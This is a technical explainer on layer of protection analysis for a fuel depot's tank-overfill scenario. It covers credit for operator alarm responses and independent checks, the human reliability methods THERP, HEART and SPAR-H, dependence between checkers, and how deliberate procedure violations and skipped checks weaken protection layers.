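The Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, last updated in 2020, divides safety alarms into two classes according to how much risk reduction a company claims for them. An alarm claimed to reduce risk by a factor of up to ten needs more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than an ordinary alarm. If the company claims more than a factor of ten, the alarm and the operator's response become part of a safety instrumented system and have to meet IEC 61511. To claim a PFD of 0.05, a factor of 20, a site would have to assess the sensor, the operator and the valve against that standard. HSE's fuel-storage guidance also supports the industry view that a company can't claim SIL 2 for any function that relies on an operator's response.

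### When the same operator must answer the alarm

The depot's result of 0.0001 fatal accidents a year depends on a second person to answer the alarm. Suppose only one operator is on duty at night. The alarm layer then earns no credit, and its PFD becomes 1:

1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year

This is ten times the depot's target. Clearer instructions and more drills would not restore the credit, because they don't provide a second person.

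A second operator on the same shift may not be enough either. Under the work-group rule, the result is still 0.001 unless the exception for distance, time or repeated alarms applies. The Health and Safety Executive would look at how independent the two operators are of each other.

During a long transfer, the operator who made the mistake may have gone home by the time the alarm sounds. If this happened half the time, and the next operator had a PFD of 0.1, the average frequency would be 0.00055 a year, still more than five times the target. The next operator may also have accepted the wrong figure for free space at the handover and so be slow to believe the alarm. To claim the full credit, the depot would have to arrange its rota so that someone other than the operator who made the mistake always answers the alarm.

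### The dispute over crediting people

Bridges and colleagues think companies credit operators too rarely. They blame this partly on "a prejudice against using a human response as an IPL" and partly on a lack of trust in the teams that carry out hazard studies. They argue that instruments fail too, so human fallibility is no reason to refuse credit altogether. As consultants who sell this kind of work, they have an interest in persuading companies to do more of it.

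The regulator's position seems stricter. The Health and Safety Executive refuses credit on any of the grounds that Chambers lists: shared sensors, shared shut-off equipment or competing duties. But both sides accept a PFD of 0.1 for a suitable response, and both want practice and records.

The consultants and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) differ most over competing duties and whether a colleague can count as protection. The four screening questions do not cover competing duties, so an operator busy with three other tanks could pass them and still fail HSE's test. The consultants are stricter about colleagues and would normally exclude everyone on the shift that made the error, while HSE may accept a colleague who is sufficiently independent.

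Most of the companies the consultants deal with do not test responses to alarms, so by the consultants' own rules they should not claim the credit. That is a better reason than prejudice for refusing it. Eastman Chemical's experience fits this explanation. Chastain and Bridges report in *When Are Human IPLs Valid* that the company stopped using human protection layers until it had set up a validation programme, and then resumed.

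Chambers found similar weaknesses in the studies that companies sent to the regulator. Analysts seldom examined the operator's task in detail, and some took error rates from unsuitable sources. Some considered the operator but overlooked the equipment they would use. He also warned that trying to quantify human reliability can distract engineers from finding ways to prevent the errors.

Before the Buncefield explosion, tank filling relied on operators both to control the process and to reduce the risk. Afterwards, sites kept the operators and added an automatic final layer. The Health and Safety Executive now expects large petrol tanks to have overfill protection of at least SIL 1, preferably automatic. At these sites, the dispute is about how much credit an operator's action can earn in addition to the automatic system's.

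### Operator cross-checks

The depot could have a second person check the first operator's work instead of relying on someone to answer an alarm. The Health and Safety Executive's fuel-storage guidance covers checks before a transfer, such as confirming valve positions and free space, and checks during filling, such as measuring the level. A check before the transfer makes the initiating event less frequent, while a check during filling may form part of a protection layer if the checker can also stop the flow. Chambers says that companies often claim credit for a check that only detects the hazard.

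Operators' checks of their own work earn no separate credit, because their basic error rate already includes them. A check by someone else can earn credit if it is independent and effective, a formal procedure requires it, and the site keeps records. Informal walks around the tanks earn no credit, even when they are useful.

The analyst has to explain why the checker would notice something that the first person missed. The Health and Safety Executive gives the example of an operator who has to open a manual valve:

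- If the operator forgets the valve altogether, nobody may call the checker, because finishing the job is what prompts the check.
- If the operator opens the wrong valve and then points it out to the checker, the checker may confirm that it is open without realising that it is the wrong one.
- If the operator opens the right valve only partway, the checker may see nothing that the operator could not see.

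A check can make the first person less careful, because they expect someone else to catch any mistake. Checkers may also be reluctant to question an experienced colleague. The guidance describes four levels of dependence between the two people, from complete to low, but gives no standard probabilities for them. The Health and Safety Executive advises analysts who cannot justify a benefit from the check to claim none.

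At the depot, a supervisor who signs the operator's calculation adds little protection. A second person who measures the tank and works out the free space without seeing the first answer has a much better chance of finding an error. If that person caught nine errors in ten, the initiating frequency would fall from 1 to 0.1 a year. Even with no credit for the alarm, the accident frequency would return to 0.0001 a year. The depot would need evidence for that detection rate and would have to ensure that nobody started the transfer until the two answers agreed.

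### Batch work and devices that prevent errors

*Use of Procedural Based Controls in Layer of Protection Analysis* (2008) pointed out that procedures are often the only way to control hazards during batch work, start-up and shutdown, yet the CCPS's LOPA book gave them little credit. The paper proposed a checklist for deciding which procedural controls could count as independent protection layers.

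A procedure does not become more reliable because there are no alternatives. If a start-up has no other protection, a high accident frequency is a useful warning. But some steps in batch work resemble an alarm response. For example, a laboratory might test a sample after one stage, and a separate person might have to stop the batch if the result is outside its limits. Bridges and Clark accept responses to readings and sample results as possible layers, so an analyst could apply the same tests to this step as to an alarm response.

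Bridges and colleagues offer another solution, which is to install devices that stop an error from taking effect. They report that analysts used LOPA to assess a task at a copper smelter and included error-prevention layers that other sites may not have considered. They believe that it is always possible to find such layers, even when human error dominates the scenario. Their list includes the following devices, with the consultants' own PFDs:

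| Device | How it works | PFD |
|---|---|---|
| Swing elbow | A movable piece of pipe can connect only one line at a time | 0.001 |
| Captive key | The key to one valve comes free only when another valve is in the safe position | 0.01 |
| Unique connection | A hose fits only the correct coupling | 0.01 |
| Instrumented permissive | A valve stays shut until a reading is within the safe range | 0.1 to 0.01 |
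| Spring-closing valve | The valve closes when the operator lets go of the handle | Usually 0.1 |
| Bar-code reader | The operator scans each item to confirm the right sequence | 1 to 0.1 |

Most of these are engineered controls, but they still need rules. An operator can tie a spring-closing valve open, and a captive key gives no protection if people can copy it. Bridges and colleagues would let only one person at a site replace keys. A captive key can be inexpensive, at $500 to $1,000 by their estimate.

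The depot could install a permissive that keeps the inlet valve shut unless the tank has room for the planned delivery. With a PFD of 0.1, it would bring the accident frequency back to 0.0001 a year even if the same operator had to answer the alarm. The permissive would need a level sensor separate from the automatic shut-off's, and it should take the delivery size from the supplier's records. If the operator typed in the figure, the mistake that started the transfer could also defeat the permissive.

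## Estimating how often people make mistakes when following a procedure

In the depot example, the operator starts one transfer in 100 without enough space in the tank. Analysts get figures like this from human reliability analysis, a group of methods for estimating the probability of human error. They start with a probability for the type of task, then adjust it for factors such as stress, training and the quality of the procedure.

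Three of the best-known methods are THERP, HEART and SPAR-H. THERP builds an estimate from the individual steps of a job, while HEART and SPAR-H usually treat the job as a whole.

### THERP

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) grew out of studies of weapons work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, and Alan Swain and colleagues there adapted it for nuclear power. Boring and Gertman (2016), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), teach it in roughly these steps:

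1. Break the job into subtasks and draw a tree that branches at each one into success and failure.
2. Find the closest match to each subtask in the handbook's tables and read off its nominal error probability.
3. Multiply that figure to allow for stress, the type of task and the person's experience.
4. Raise it if an earlier failure makes this one more likely.
5. Multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in failure, then add up the paths.

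If someone has a chance to catch the error, the analyst also multiplies by the probability that they miss it.

The final 1983 edition of Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* gives separate probabilities for failing to use a document and for missing a step in it.

| Failure to use the document | Probability |
|---|---|
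| Operating procedure, normal conditions | 0.01 |
| Operating procedure, abnormal conditions | 0.005 |
| List for changing or restoring valves | 0.01 |
| Test or calibration procedure | 0.05 |
| Maintenance procedure | 0.3 |
| Checklist (failure to use it properly) | 0.5 |

| Omission of a step | Probability per step |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 steps, tick boxes used correctly | 0.001 |
| More than 10 steps, tick boxes used correctly | 0.003 |
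| Up to 10 steps, no tick boxes or boxes misused | 0.003 |
| More than 10 steps, no tick boxes or boxes misused | 0.01 |
| Procedure available but not used | 0.05 |

Using a checklist properly means reading one item, doing it and ticking it before reading the next. The handbook assumes that people fail to do this half the time. Someone who does six steps from memory and then ticks all the boxes gets little of the protection the checklist is meant to provide.

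Suppose the depot's filling procedure has 15 steps and no tick boxes, and one of the steps is to measure the free space. Operators use the procedure 99 per cent of the time, so the probability of missing that step is:

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0104

If the depot adds tick boxes, operators use them properly only half the time:

0.99 × (0.5 × 0.003 + 0.5 × 0.01) + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0069

The boxes cut the error rate by about a third. If supervisors could get everyone to use them properly, the rate would fall to about 0.0035, a cut of two-thirds.

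The same tables can be used to estimate how often technicians fail to return the automatic shut-off to service after a test. If the step is in a long test procedure without tick boxes, the probability of missing it is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.012. If it is in a maintenance procedure, which people ignore far more often, the probability is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.022. These are close to the 0.01 in the depot example and the 0.02 that Dowell and colleagues use for typical plants.

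All these figures are uncertain. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), a draft of the same handbook, generally advises allowing a factor of three either way for a probability between 0.001 and 0.01, and a factor of ten below 0.001. The tabulated values are medians, but a frequency calculation needs the mean. The handbook assumes that error rates follow a lognormal distribution, so the mean is about 25 per cent above the median when the uncertainty factor is three, and 2.7 times the median when it is ten.

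The adjustments for stress rest on even less evidence, because Swain and Guttmann could find no objective data for them and relied on judgement. Under moderately high stress, they double the error probability for step-by-step work and multiply it by five if the operator has to keep reacting to changing readings, so a probability of 0.003 becomes 0.006 or 0.015. They also double the probability when a job is so dull that people stop paying attention, which could apply to watching a tank fill for 24 hours.

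### HEART

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the British human factors specialist Jerry Williams published in 1986, is quicker. The analyst chooses a generic type of task, each with a nominal error probability, and then picks from a list of 38 error-producing conditions. Each condition has a maximum effect, the factor by which it could multiply the error probability at its worst. The analyst judges what proportion of that effect applies, from 0 to 1:

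HEP = nominal probability × product over all conditions of [(maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1]

The closest generic task to filling the tank is restoring or shifting a system to a new state by following procedures, with some checking. Its nominal error probability is 0.003. Suppose operators are sometimes short of time to spot and correct a mistake. This condition has a maximum effect of 11, and the analyst judges that a tenth of it applies. Suppose the procedure is also unclear. Poor information from procedures or colleagues has a maximum effect of 3, and the analyst applies half of it.

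- Shortage of time: (11 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2
- Poor information: (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2
- Error probability: 0.003 × 2 × 2 = 0.012

At 100 transfers a year, that is 1.2 errors a year. By the same calculation, a clear procedure would halve that number.

The method's weak point is that analysts must judge the proportion of each effect that applies. If another analyst judged that 0.4 of the time-shortage effect applied, the factor for time shortage would rise from 2 to 5 and the error probability would rise to 0.03. If both conditions applied in full, the error probability would be 0.099. A reviewer should therefore ask for the reasons behind each proportion, such as timings of the job or interviews with operators. Analysts can also count a problem twice, for example by choosing a generic task that already assumes hurried work and then adding time shortage as a separate condition.

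### SPAR-H

The Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human method (SPAR-H) is a simplified method for the NRC's models of nuclear plant risk. It divides work into diagnosis, such as deciding whether to start a pump, and action, such as starting it. The nominal error probabilities are 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst multiplies each by eight performance factors:

HEP = nominal probability × time × stress × complexity × experience × procedures × ergonomics × fitness for duty × work processes

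If a job involves both diagnosis and action, the analyst adds the two results. A factor has a multiplier of 1 if it is normal or if the analyst knows too little about it.

The worksheets in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), an earlier version of the NRC course, multiply the probability of error by 50 if the procedure is missing, 20 if it is incomplete and 5 if it is available but poor. They halve the probability of a diagnosis error if the procedure helps the operator work from symptoms to a cause. The next table applies the multipliers to the depot, treating the decision about free space as diagnosis and the start of the transfer as action.

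| Procedure | Multiplier | Diagnosis | Action | Total | Errors in 100 transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 1.1 |
| Poor | 5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.055 | 5.5 |
| Incomplete | 20 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 22 |
| Missing | 50 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 55 |

The bottom row is hard to believe for a depot. Operators who fill the same tank twice a week are unlikely to get it wrong more than half the time just because the job has no written procedure. The multiplier makes more sense for a nuclear crew facing a rare emergency, where the procedure contains knowledge that the crew cannot memorize. The top row depends on how the analyst classifies the job. If the analyst treated the whole job as action, its error probability would be 0.001 instead of 0.011.

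Several bad conditions together can push the simple product above 1. With a poor procedure (5), low experience (10) and high stress (2), the combined multiplier is 100, which would make a diagnosis error certain. When three or more factors are worse than normal, SPAR-H therefore uses a different formula, in which N is the nominal probability and M the combined multiplier:

HEP = N × M ÷ [N × (M − 1) + 1]

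The result here is 1 ÷ 1.99, or about 0.5.

Faults in procedures can go unnoticed for a long time. In a review of 37 nuclear operating events that Kelly and Boring reproduce, inadequate procedures appeared 18 times as a latent error, made well before the event, and only once as an error that triggered it. An analyst who rates the depot's procedure as adequate should have someone walk through it at the tank, because many transfers without incident may not have exposed its faults.

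### When one mistake makes the next more likely

A colleague who misses one error in ten when checking unrelated work may miss far more when checking a friend's calculation. The THERP term for this is dependence. It can be direct, as when one failure makes the next task harder, or indirect, as when stress leads operators to leave their decisions to a supervisor.

THERP has five levels of dependence. The equations below give the probability that the second person fails once the first has made a mistake, where P is the probability that the second person fails when the two tasks are independent. The last two columns apply the equations to the depot, where the operator makes one error a year and a colleague checks the free space.

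| Dependence | Probability of second failure | Uncaught errors a year, P = 0.1 | Uncaught errors a year, P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19P) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + P) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An independent check reduces the initiating frequency tenfold, from 1 to 0.1 a year. Under moderate dependence the frequency falls only to about 0.23, and under high dependence to 0.55. On the night shift, the alarm earns no credit because the same operator answers it, so the three cases give 0.0001, 0.00023 and 0.00055 fatal accidents a year, and only the independent check meets the depot's target.

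A more careful checker helps little if dependence remains. Under high dependence, making the checker ten times better at spotting errors reduces the initiating frequency only from 0.55 to 0.505, because the equation never gives less than 0.5.

SPAR-H bases the level of dependence on whether the same crew does both tasks, whether the tasks are close together in time and in the same place, and whether the second task provides additional cues. Dependence is complete when the same crew does both tasks in the same place at nearly the same time, even with additional cues. A supervisor who stands beside the operator and signs the calculation would therefore get no credit. If a colleague on the same shift checked straight away from another location, dependence would be high. A check by a different crew, well separated in time, would still have low dependence. SPAR-H's criteria concern successive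 tasks in an accident, so applying them to a checker is an analogy, but the results are close to Bridges and colleagues' rule of counting a work group only once.

Dependence matters more as the number of checks grows. Suppose the operator makes an error in one transfer in 100, and three colleagues each miss one error in ten. If all the checks were independent, one transfer in 100,000 would go ahead with an uncaught error. SPAR-H requires at least moderate dependence for the third error in a sequence and at least high dependence for the fourth. If the first checker also has moderate dependence, the probability is:

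0.01 × 0.23 × 0.23 × 0.55 = 0.00029

That is 29 times higher. A benchmark exercise run from Ispra in Italy in the 1980s showed the same problem in real analyses. *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring and Joe, 2014) reports that teams who divided a task more finely got lower error probabilities. Those teams had not accounted properly for dependence, and their estimates were unrealistically low. An analyst can therefore make a procedure look safer just by splitting it into more steps and checks.

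### How accurate the estimates are

The three methods gave the depot error probabilities of 0.010, 0.012 and 0.011. Their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right. Boring and Blackman examined the origins of SPAR-H's multipliers, most of which go back to THERP, so those two methods share much of their data and judgement. The HEART result depended on the proportions chosen, and the SPAR-H result depended on treating part of the job as diagnosis. A proper test would compare the estimates with how often people make mistakes in practice.

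*A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (Gore, Dukelow and colleagues, 1995) compared error estimates from ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, with records of the simulator examinations that licensed nuclear operators take to keep their qualification. The operators failed 45 of the 4,071 critical tasks in the records, or 1.1 per cent. Examiners then used ASEP to estimate the error probability for a random sample of 162 tasks and for all 45 failures.

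On average, ASEP's estimates were about twice the observed failure rate. The small estimates showed little or no bias, while the large ones were clearly too high. The estimates also tended to be higher for tasks operators failed more often, so the method could distinguish hard tasks from easy ones to some extent.

The 1.1 per cent is not a general rate of human error. The operators were licensed and knew an examiner was watching. Gore and colleagues measured how individuals performed after the diagnosis, but did not test how well a crew corrects its members' errors. They had little information on the procedures or equipment at each plant, and did not examine whether people perform as well in a real accident as in a simulator.

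In a study published in 1997, Barry Kirwan tested THERP, HEART and a third method against known error rates. Thirty British assessors, ten for each method, estimated the error probabilities of 30 tasks. About 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 38 per cent were within a factor of three. That accuracy is useful for a method that works in powers of ten, but more than a quarter of the estimates were off by more than a factor of ten.

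Later studies used complete crews. In the International HRA Empirical Study, 14 nuclear crews dealt with simulated emergencies at the Halden laboratory in Norway, and 13 teams of analysts predicted their performance without seeing the results. Estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. Most methods had only one team, so the organisers could not easily distinguish weaknesses in a method from weaknesses in how the team applied it. A follow-up study in the United States therefore gave each of four methods, including SPAR-H and ASEP, to at least two teams. Estimates still varied between teams using the same method, partly because the teams disagreed about what would make the task difficult.

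Neither study could check small probabilities directly. If 14 crews all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The American study had only four crews, which raises that limit to 53 per cent. The studies are better evidence of whether analysts can identify the difficult actions and explain why crews struggle with them.

### Using the figures at a chemical plant

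None of these studies measured errors at a chemical plant or fuel depot. Nuclear control room crews train regularly on simulators and work from detailed emergency procedures. A depot operator may work outdoors and alone, but does the same simple job far more often, so the operator's error rate could be higher or lower than a control room crew's. According to HSE's review of human reliability methods for major-hazard sites, the published information on many of the methods is incomplete.

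The methods also cover some errors better than others. Boring and Joe explain that analysts can easily ask what happens if someone omits each step of a procedure, but struggle to predict the extra or mistaken actions people might take. The methods are also weak on latent errors by designers, managers and maintenance staff. In a set of nuclear events that Boring and Joe cite, latent errors were four times as common as errors with an immediate effect. At the depot, an estimate for the operator would not include the manager's error in approving a procedure with the wrong tank capacity. Deliberate departures from the rules also need separate treatment.

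Petro-HRA, published by a Norwegian-led group in 2017, adapts SPAR-H to the oil and gas industry. It uses a nominal error probability of 0.01 for every task, so analysts don't have to classify tasks as diagnosis or action. It also revises the performance factors and the guidance on choosing their levels, and requires analysts to study the task in detail before they calculate anything. These changes make it a better starting point than SPAR-H for a refinery or an offshore platform, but its numbers still come largely from SPAR-H and expert judgement, not from counts of errors at oil and gas sites.

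Newer data may eventually improve the estimates. The NRC has compiled human error data for its latest method, IDHEAS-ECA, and plans to add more. The collection mixes measured error rates with rankings and the frequencies of different causes, so an analyst cannot simply look up a rate for filling a petrol tank.

For the depot, the methods can support an error probability of around 0.01, but they are not precise enough to distinguish 0.010 from 0.012. They are more useful for comparing possible improvements, such as rewriting the procedure or separating the checker from the operator. Swain and Guttmann considered their figures adequate for comparing equipment, procedures and working practices within a plant, but only for rough comparisons between plants.

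The depot can also test the estimate against its own records. At 100 transfers a year, an error probability of 0.01 would mean about five errors in five years. If the records show 20, the analyst should use 0.04, which would raise the accident frequency to 0.0004 a year. If the records show no errors, they must cover about 300 transfers, or three years, for the depot to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.01. The records have to include every transfer that began without enough space, even if the operator noticed in time and no alarm sounded.

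## Allowing for people who knowingly skip the procedure

The depot's error probability of 0.01 applies to operators who are trying to follow the procedure. Some operators know they should measure the free space and decide not to, perhaps because the tank was half empty yesterday and a ship is waiting. Analysts call this a violation, and most error-rate methods do not cover it.

### Violations, errors and sabotage

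HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999) defines a violation as any deliberate deviation from a rule, procedure, instruction or regulation. It treats errors separately because errors and violations need different remedies. An operator who forgets to measure the tank has had a lapse, and one who reaches for the wrong valve has made a slip. An operator who subtracts the level from the capacity of a different tank, believing the figure is right, has made a mistake. Reminders and clearer instructions can help with all three, but they do little for someone who knows the rule and has decided to break it.

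HSE sorts violations into three types:

| Type | What prompts it | Example at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | The work group treats the shortcut as normal | Nobody on the night shift measures the tank, and new operators learn the job that way |
| Situational | Conditions make the rule hard to follow | The measuring tape is broken and a ship is waiting |
| Exceptional | Something has gone wrong, and breaking the rule seems worth the risk | A ship springs a leak, and the operator takes its fuel ashore without measuring |

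*Bending The Rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 2016) adds violations that people commit to relieve boredom or impress others, which are more common during long spells of monitoring. Some violations turn out well. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, guidance from the Irish safety regulator (HSA), gives the landing of an airliner on the Hudson River as an example of an exceptional violation. Some critics argue that departures from procedure often keep plants safe.

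Sabotage differs from knowingly skipping a procedure because the saboteur wants the harm. In *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason writes that violators intend to break the rule but not to cause the bad outcome. HSE considers sabotage very rare at work. A saboteur can choose the worst moment and disable several layers together, so an analyst cannot treat the layers' failures as independent and multiply their probabilities, as LOPA does. The risk from hostile people, including some users of AI systems, therefore needs a separate assessment.

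### Why estimates leave violations out

*INTENT* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 1992) explains that THERP covers errors such as selecting the wrong control, but not a decision to work outside the procedure. Analysts struggle to anticipate such decisions and have little data on how often people make them. Gertman and colleagues searched a US data bank of nuclear error rates and found no rates for errors of this kind.

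THERP's figure of 0.05 per step is for people who attempt the job from memory instead of using the written procedure, so it doesn't apply to an operator who leaves out a measurement every time because they think it is pointless.

To fill the gap, Gertman and colleagues asked seven human factors specialists to estimate probabilities for 20 kinds of decision error under the best and worst working conditions. The estimates ran from 0.00006 to 0.075 for bypassing a procedure when the consequences could be catastrophic, and from 0.0012 to 0.12 for a checker tolerating a discrepancy. The first range spans a factor of more than 1,000, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how the analyst rates the site's working conditions. In *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, Bell and Holroyd (2009) thought the method potentially useful for major-hazard sites but found little evidence that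 anyone had used it.

Leaving violations out makes the estimate too low. Suppose the depot's operators knowingly skip the measurement in 20 of their 100 transfers a year, and one in 20 of those tanks turns out not to have enough space. The other 80 transfers keep the usual error rate:

80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.8 a year

The accident frequency rises from 0.0001 to 0.00018 a year. The analyst should make this correction if the 0.01 came from a handbook, because a handbook figure doesn't include transfers that went wrong when someone skipped the measurement. A figure from the depot's own records already includes them.

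Violations can also undermine other layers of protection. Hudson and colleagues point out that people who break a rule nearly always assume that everyone else will do the right thing. An operator may skip a measurement, expecting the alarm to catch any problem, while a technician leaves the alarm in bypass, expecting the operator to take the measurement.

### What people report about themselves

In *CARMAN*, Embrey describes a survey of nearly 400 operators and managers in the petrochemical industry. Seventy-five per cent said they used procedures for safety-critical tasks, compared with 30 per cent for diagnosing problems and 10 per cent for routine tasks. Among those who said they used a procedure, only 58 per cent had it open in front of them while they worked. Embrey therefore calculates that about 43 per cent had the document open during a safety-critical task and 6 per cent during a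 routine one.

These figures suggest that an analyst should not assume people tick off the steps as they go. They are not violation rates, because an experienced operator can perform every step correctly without looking at the document. More than half of the operators kept private notes on how to do their jobs, so their methods may have differed from the official ones and from each other.

Hudson and colleagues report a survey in which 43.7 per cent of North Sea offshore workers said they had recently broken rules. Another 33.8 per cent said they had not, but their answers suggested that they would have no great difficulty doing so. The paper does not give the survey's sample size, and the percentages could have come from as few as 71 respondents.

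Self-reports probably understate the problem. Some people will hide their violations, and Hudson and colleagues note that workers who break a rule routinely may stop thinking of it as a violation. The result is also a share of people, while an analyst needs to know how often they skip a particular step. If 44 per cent of a depot's operators had skipped a check recently, they might have skipped it in half of all transfers or in one in 100.

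### What observers see

The largest set of observations comes from airlines. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit during a normal flight. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) describes how the organisers try to stop crews from behaving better than usual for the observer. Crews can refuse to take part, observers record no names or flight numbers, and airlines agree with the pilots' association not to discipline anyone over the results.

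By 2013 the archive covered more than 20,000 flights from over 70 airlines. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that observers saw at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49 per cent of them. Many were small, such as running through a checklist from memory. The observers inferred intent from what crews said and did. If a crew missed the same callout four or five times, the observer recorded one intentional departure, though some of those crews may have been forgetful. On other flights, the pilots openly discussed breaking the rule in front of the observer.

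Flight crews that intentionally broke rules also made more accidental errors. Crews averaged 2.1 errors on flights with no intentional violations, 3.9 with one, and 7.5 with two or more. All three groups faced about the same number of outside difficulties, so harder flights do not seem to explain the pattern. Careless crews could be prone to both, so the violations may not have caused the errors. Even so, an analyst who treats skipped checks and accidental errors as independent will probably underestimate how often they occur together.

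Airlines commonly require pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is too fast. About 4 per cent of the flights had an unstable approach, and the crew abandoned the landing in only 3 per cent of those cases. If the rule applied to all of these approaches, its PFD as a protection layer was 0.97, and it deserved practically no credit. In 87 per cent of the unstable approaches, the crew landed without incident, which may have persuaded them that continuing was safe. In the other 10 per cent, the aircraft landed long, short or well off the centreline.

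Airline figures show that highly trained people may disregard a safety procedure most of the time, even when they work under detailed rules with an observer behind them. The figures cannot be used as the skip rate for a fuel depot.

### Why people skip procedures

Sometimes the procedure is at fault. In Embrey's survey, 45 per cent agreed that procedures went unused because they were out of date, and 21 per cent because they were inaccurate. Other procedures are hard to get hold of. Elliott, Grindrod and Sirett, in *Benchmarking Human Factors in the Process Industries*, examined ten British major-hazard sites and found that in some cases people had to go through a manager's office to see the procedures.

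Writing better procedures only partly solves the problem of people skipping them. In Embrey's survey, the most common reasons for not using procedures were that people preferred to rely on their own skill and experience (72 per cent) and assumed they already knew what the procedure contained (70 per cent). His firm also found that people sometimes ignored procedures even after it had made them much easier to use.

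Time pressure also leads people to skip procedures. HSE cites a study of Dutch railways in which 95 per cent of the workforce thought they could not finish on time if they followed every rule. In a 1998 study of British railway shunters, who move and couple wagons in freight yards, Rebecca Lawton found that some stayed between the wagons while asking the driver to move them. Time pressure and heavy workloads were among the reasons, and most violations came from a wish to get the job done.

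Supervisors can make a shortcut normal by tolerating it. Dickety, an HSE inspector, warns in the presentation *Procedural Compliance and Behavioural Based Safety* that the lowest standard a supervisor accepts is the highest they can expect. A manager may even praise an operator for finishing early, then discipline them when the shortcut that saved the time causes a spill. Incident reports may not reveal this pattern, because none of the ten sites that Elliott and colleagues examined looked far enough into the root causes of violations.

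Researchers disagree about how much closer supervision would help. Hudson and colleagues questioned 182 offshore operators and supervisors and found that four factors explained over 60 per cent of the variation in rule-breaking:

- They expected to have to bend the rules to get the work done.
- They felt skilled enough to manage without the procedure.
- They saw opportunities for shortcuts.
- Their work was poorly planned.

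A model based on supervision and punishment explained only 20 per cent, and adding it to the four factors raised the total by five percentage points. But these companies already supervised people closely, so there was little variation left for supervision to explain. The result doesn't show that supervision would be useless at a site that has neglected it. HSE and HSA recommend more monitoring or supervision for routine violations.

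### How the skip rate limits the credit

On the night shift, when the alarm earns no credit, the depot relies on a colleague's independent check of the free space. If the colleague always does the check but misses one error in ten, the accident frequency meets the target of 0.0001 a year.

Now suppose that the colleague skips the check in 20 per cent of transfers. The check fails whenever the colleague skips it, and also in 10 per cent of the remaining cases:

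0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28

The accident frequency is then 0.00028 a year, nearly three times the target. Better training in how to measure the tank reduces only the second term. The next table shows how often the check fails overall.

| Share of checks skipped | Misses 10% of errors when done | Misses 5% | Misses none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 24% | 20% |
| 10% | 19% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 9.75% | 5% |
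| None | 10% | 5% | 0% |

If people skip the check 20 per cent of the time, even a perfect measurement cannot reduce the number of uncaught errors more than fivefold. Halving the skip rate prevents slightly more uncaught errors than making the measurement perfect. A basic LOPA that rounds failure rates up to the next power of ten would round 0.28 up to 1 and give the check no credit.

The true figure may be worse, because people tend to skip checks when they are busy, which is also when the operator is more likely to make an error. Suppose a quarter of transfers are rushed, and the colleague skips half of the checks on rushed transfers and 10 per cent of the others, so the average is still 20 per cent. If operators make errors three times as often when they rush, half of all errors occur in rushed transfers. The probability that the colleague skips the check when there is an error is then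 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. The colleague also misses 10 per cent of errors when doing the check, so the check fails to catch 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 37 per cent of errors.

A check can also seem pointless to the person doing it. The operator makes one error in 100 transfers, so a colleague who checked them conscientiously would find about one a year. Human Reliability Associates, Embrey's consultancy, warns that operators skip checks that seem to have little value, and that checkers who rarely find anything struggle to stay independent.

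### Measuring and reducing the skip rate

An analyst who wants to credit the check should watch people doing it, including at night and when a ship is waiting. As in the airline audits, the observer should not report individuals, because operators who might be reported have little reason to behave normally. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If observers saw the colleague skip 10 of 50 checks, the true rate could be from about 10 to 34 per cent, and it could be higher still when nobody is watching.

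The depot can also make skipping easier to detect. If the colleague has to enter a reading before the transfer starts, the control system can alert a supervisor to any transfer without one. The colleague might copy the operator's figure, so someone should compare the two sets of readings from time to time. Separate tape measurements usually differ slightly, so a long run of identical figures suggests copying.

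Once the depot knows how often people skip the check, it has to find out why. Hudson et al. advise managers to ask workers what they expect they will have to do, rather than what they intend to do, because nearly everyone intends to follow the rules. If the colleague is usually at the far end of the site when a ship arrives, the depot can change the rota or allow time for the walk. HSE describes a steel erector who fell 20 metres to his death on a site that provided harnesses but nowhere to attach them, so more training in wearing a harness would not have saved him.

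Training can backfire, according to Hudson and colleagues, because people who feel more capable may see less need for the procedure. Hiring more obedient workers is also risky, because they are more likely to follow a procedure that is wrong. Respondents to Embrey's survey rated involving users in writing the procedures as the most effective improvement.

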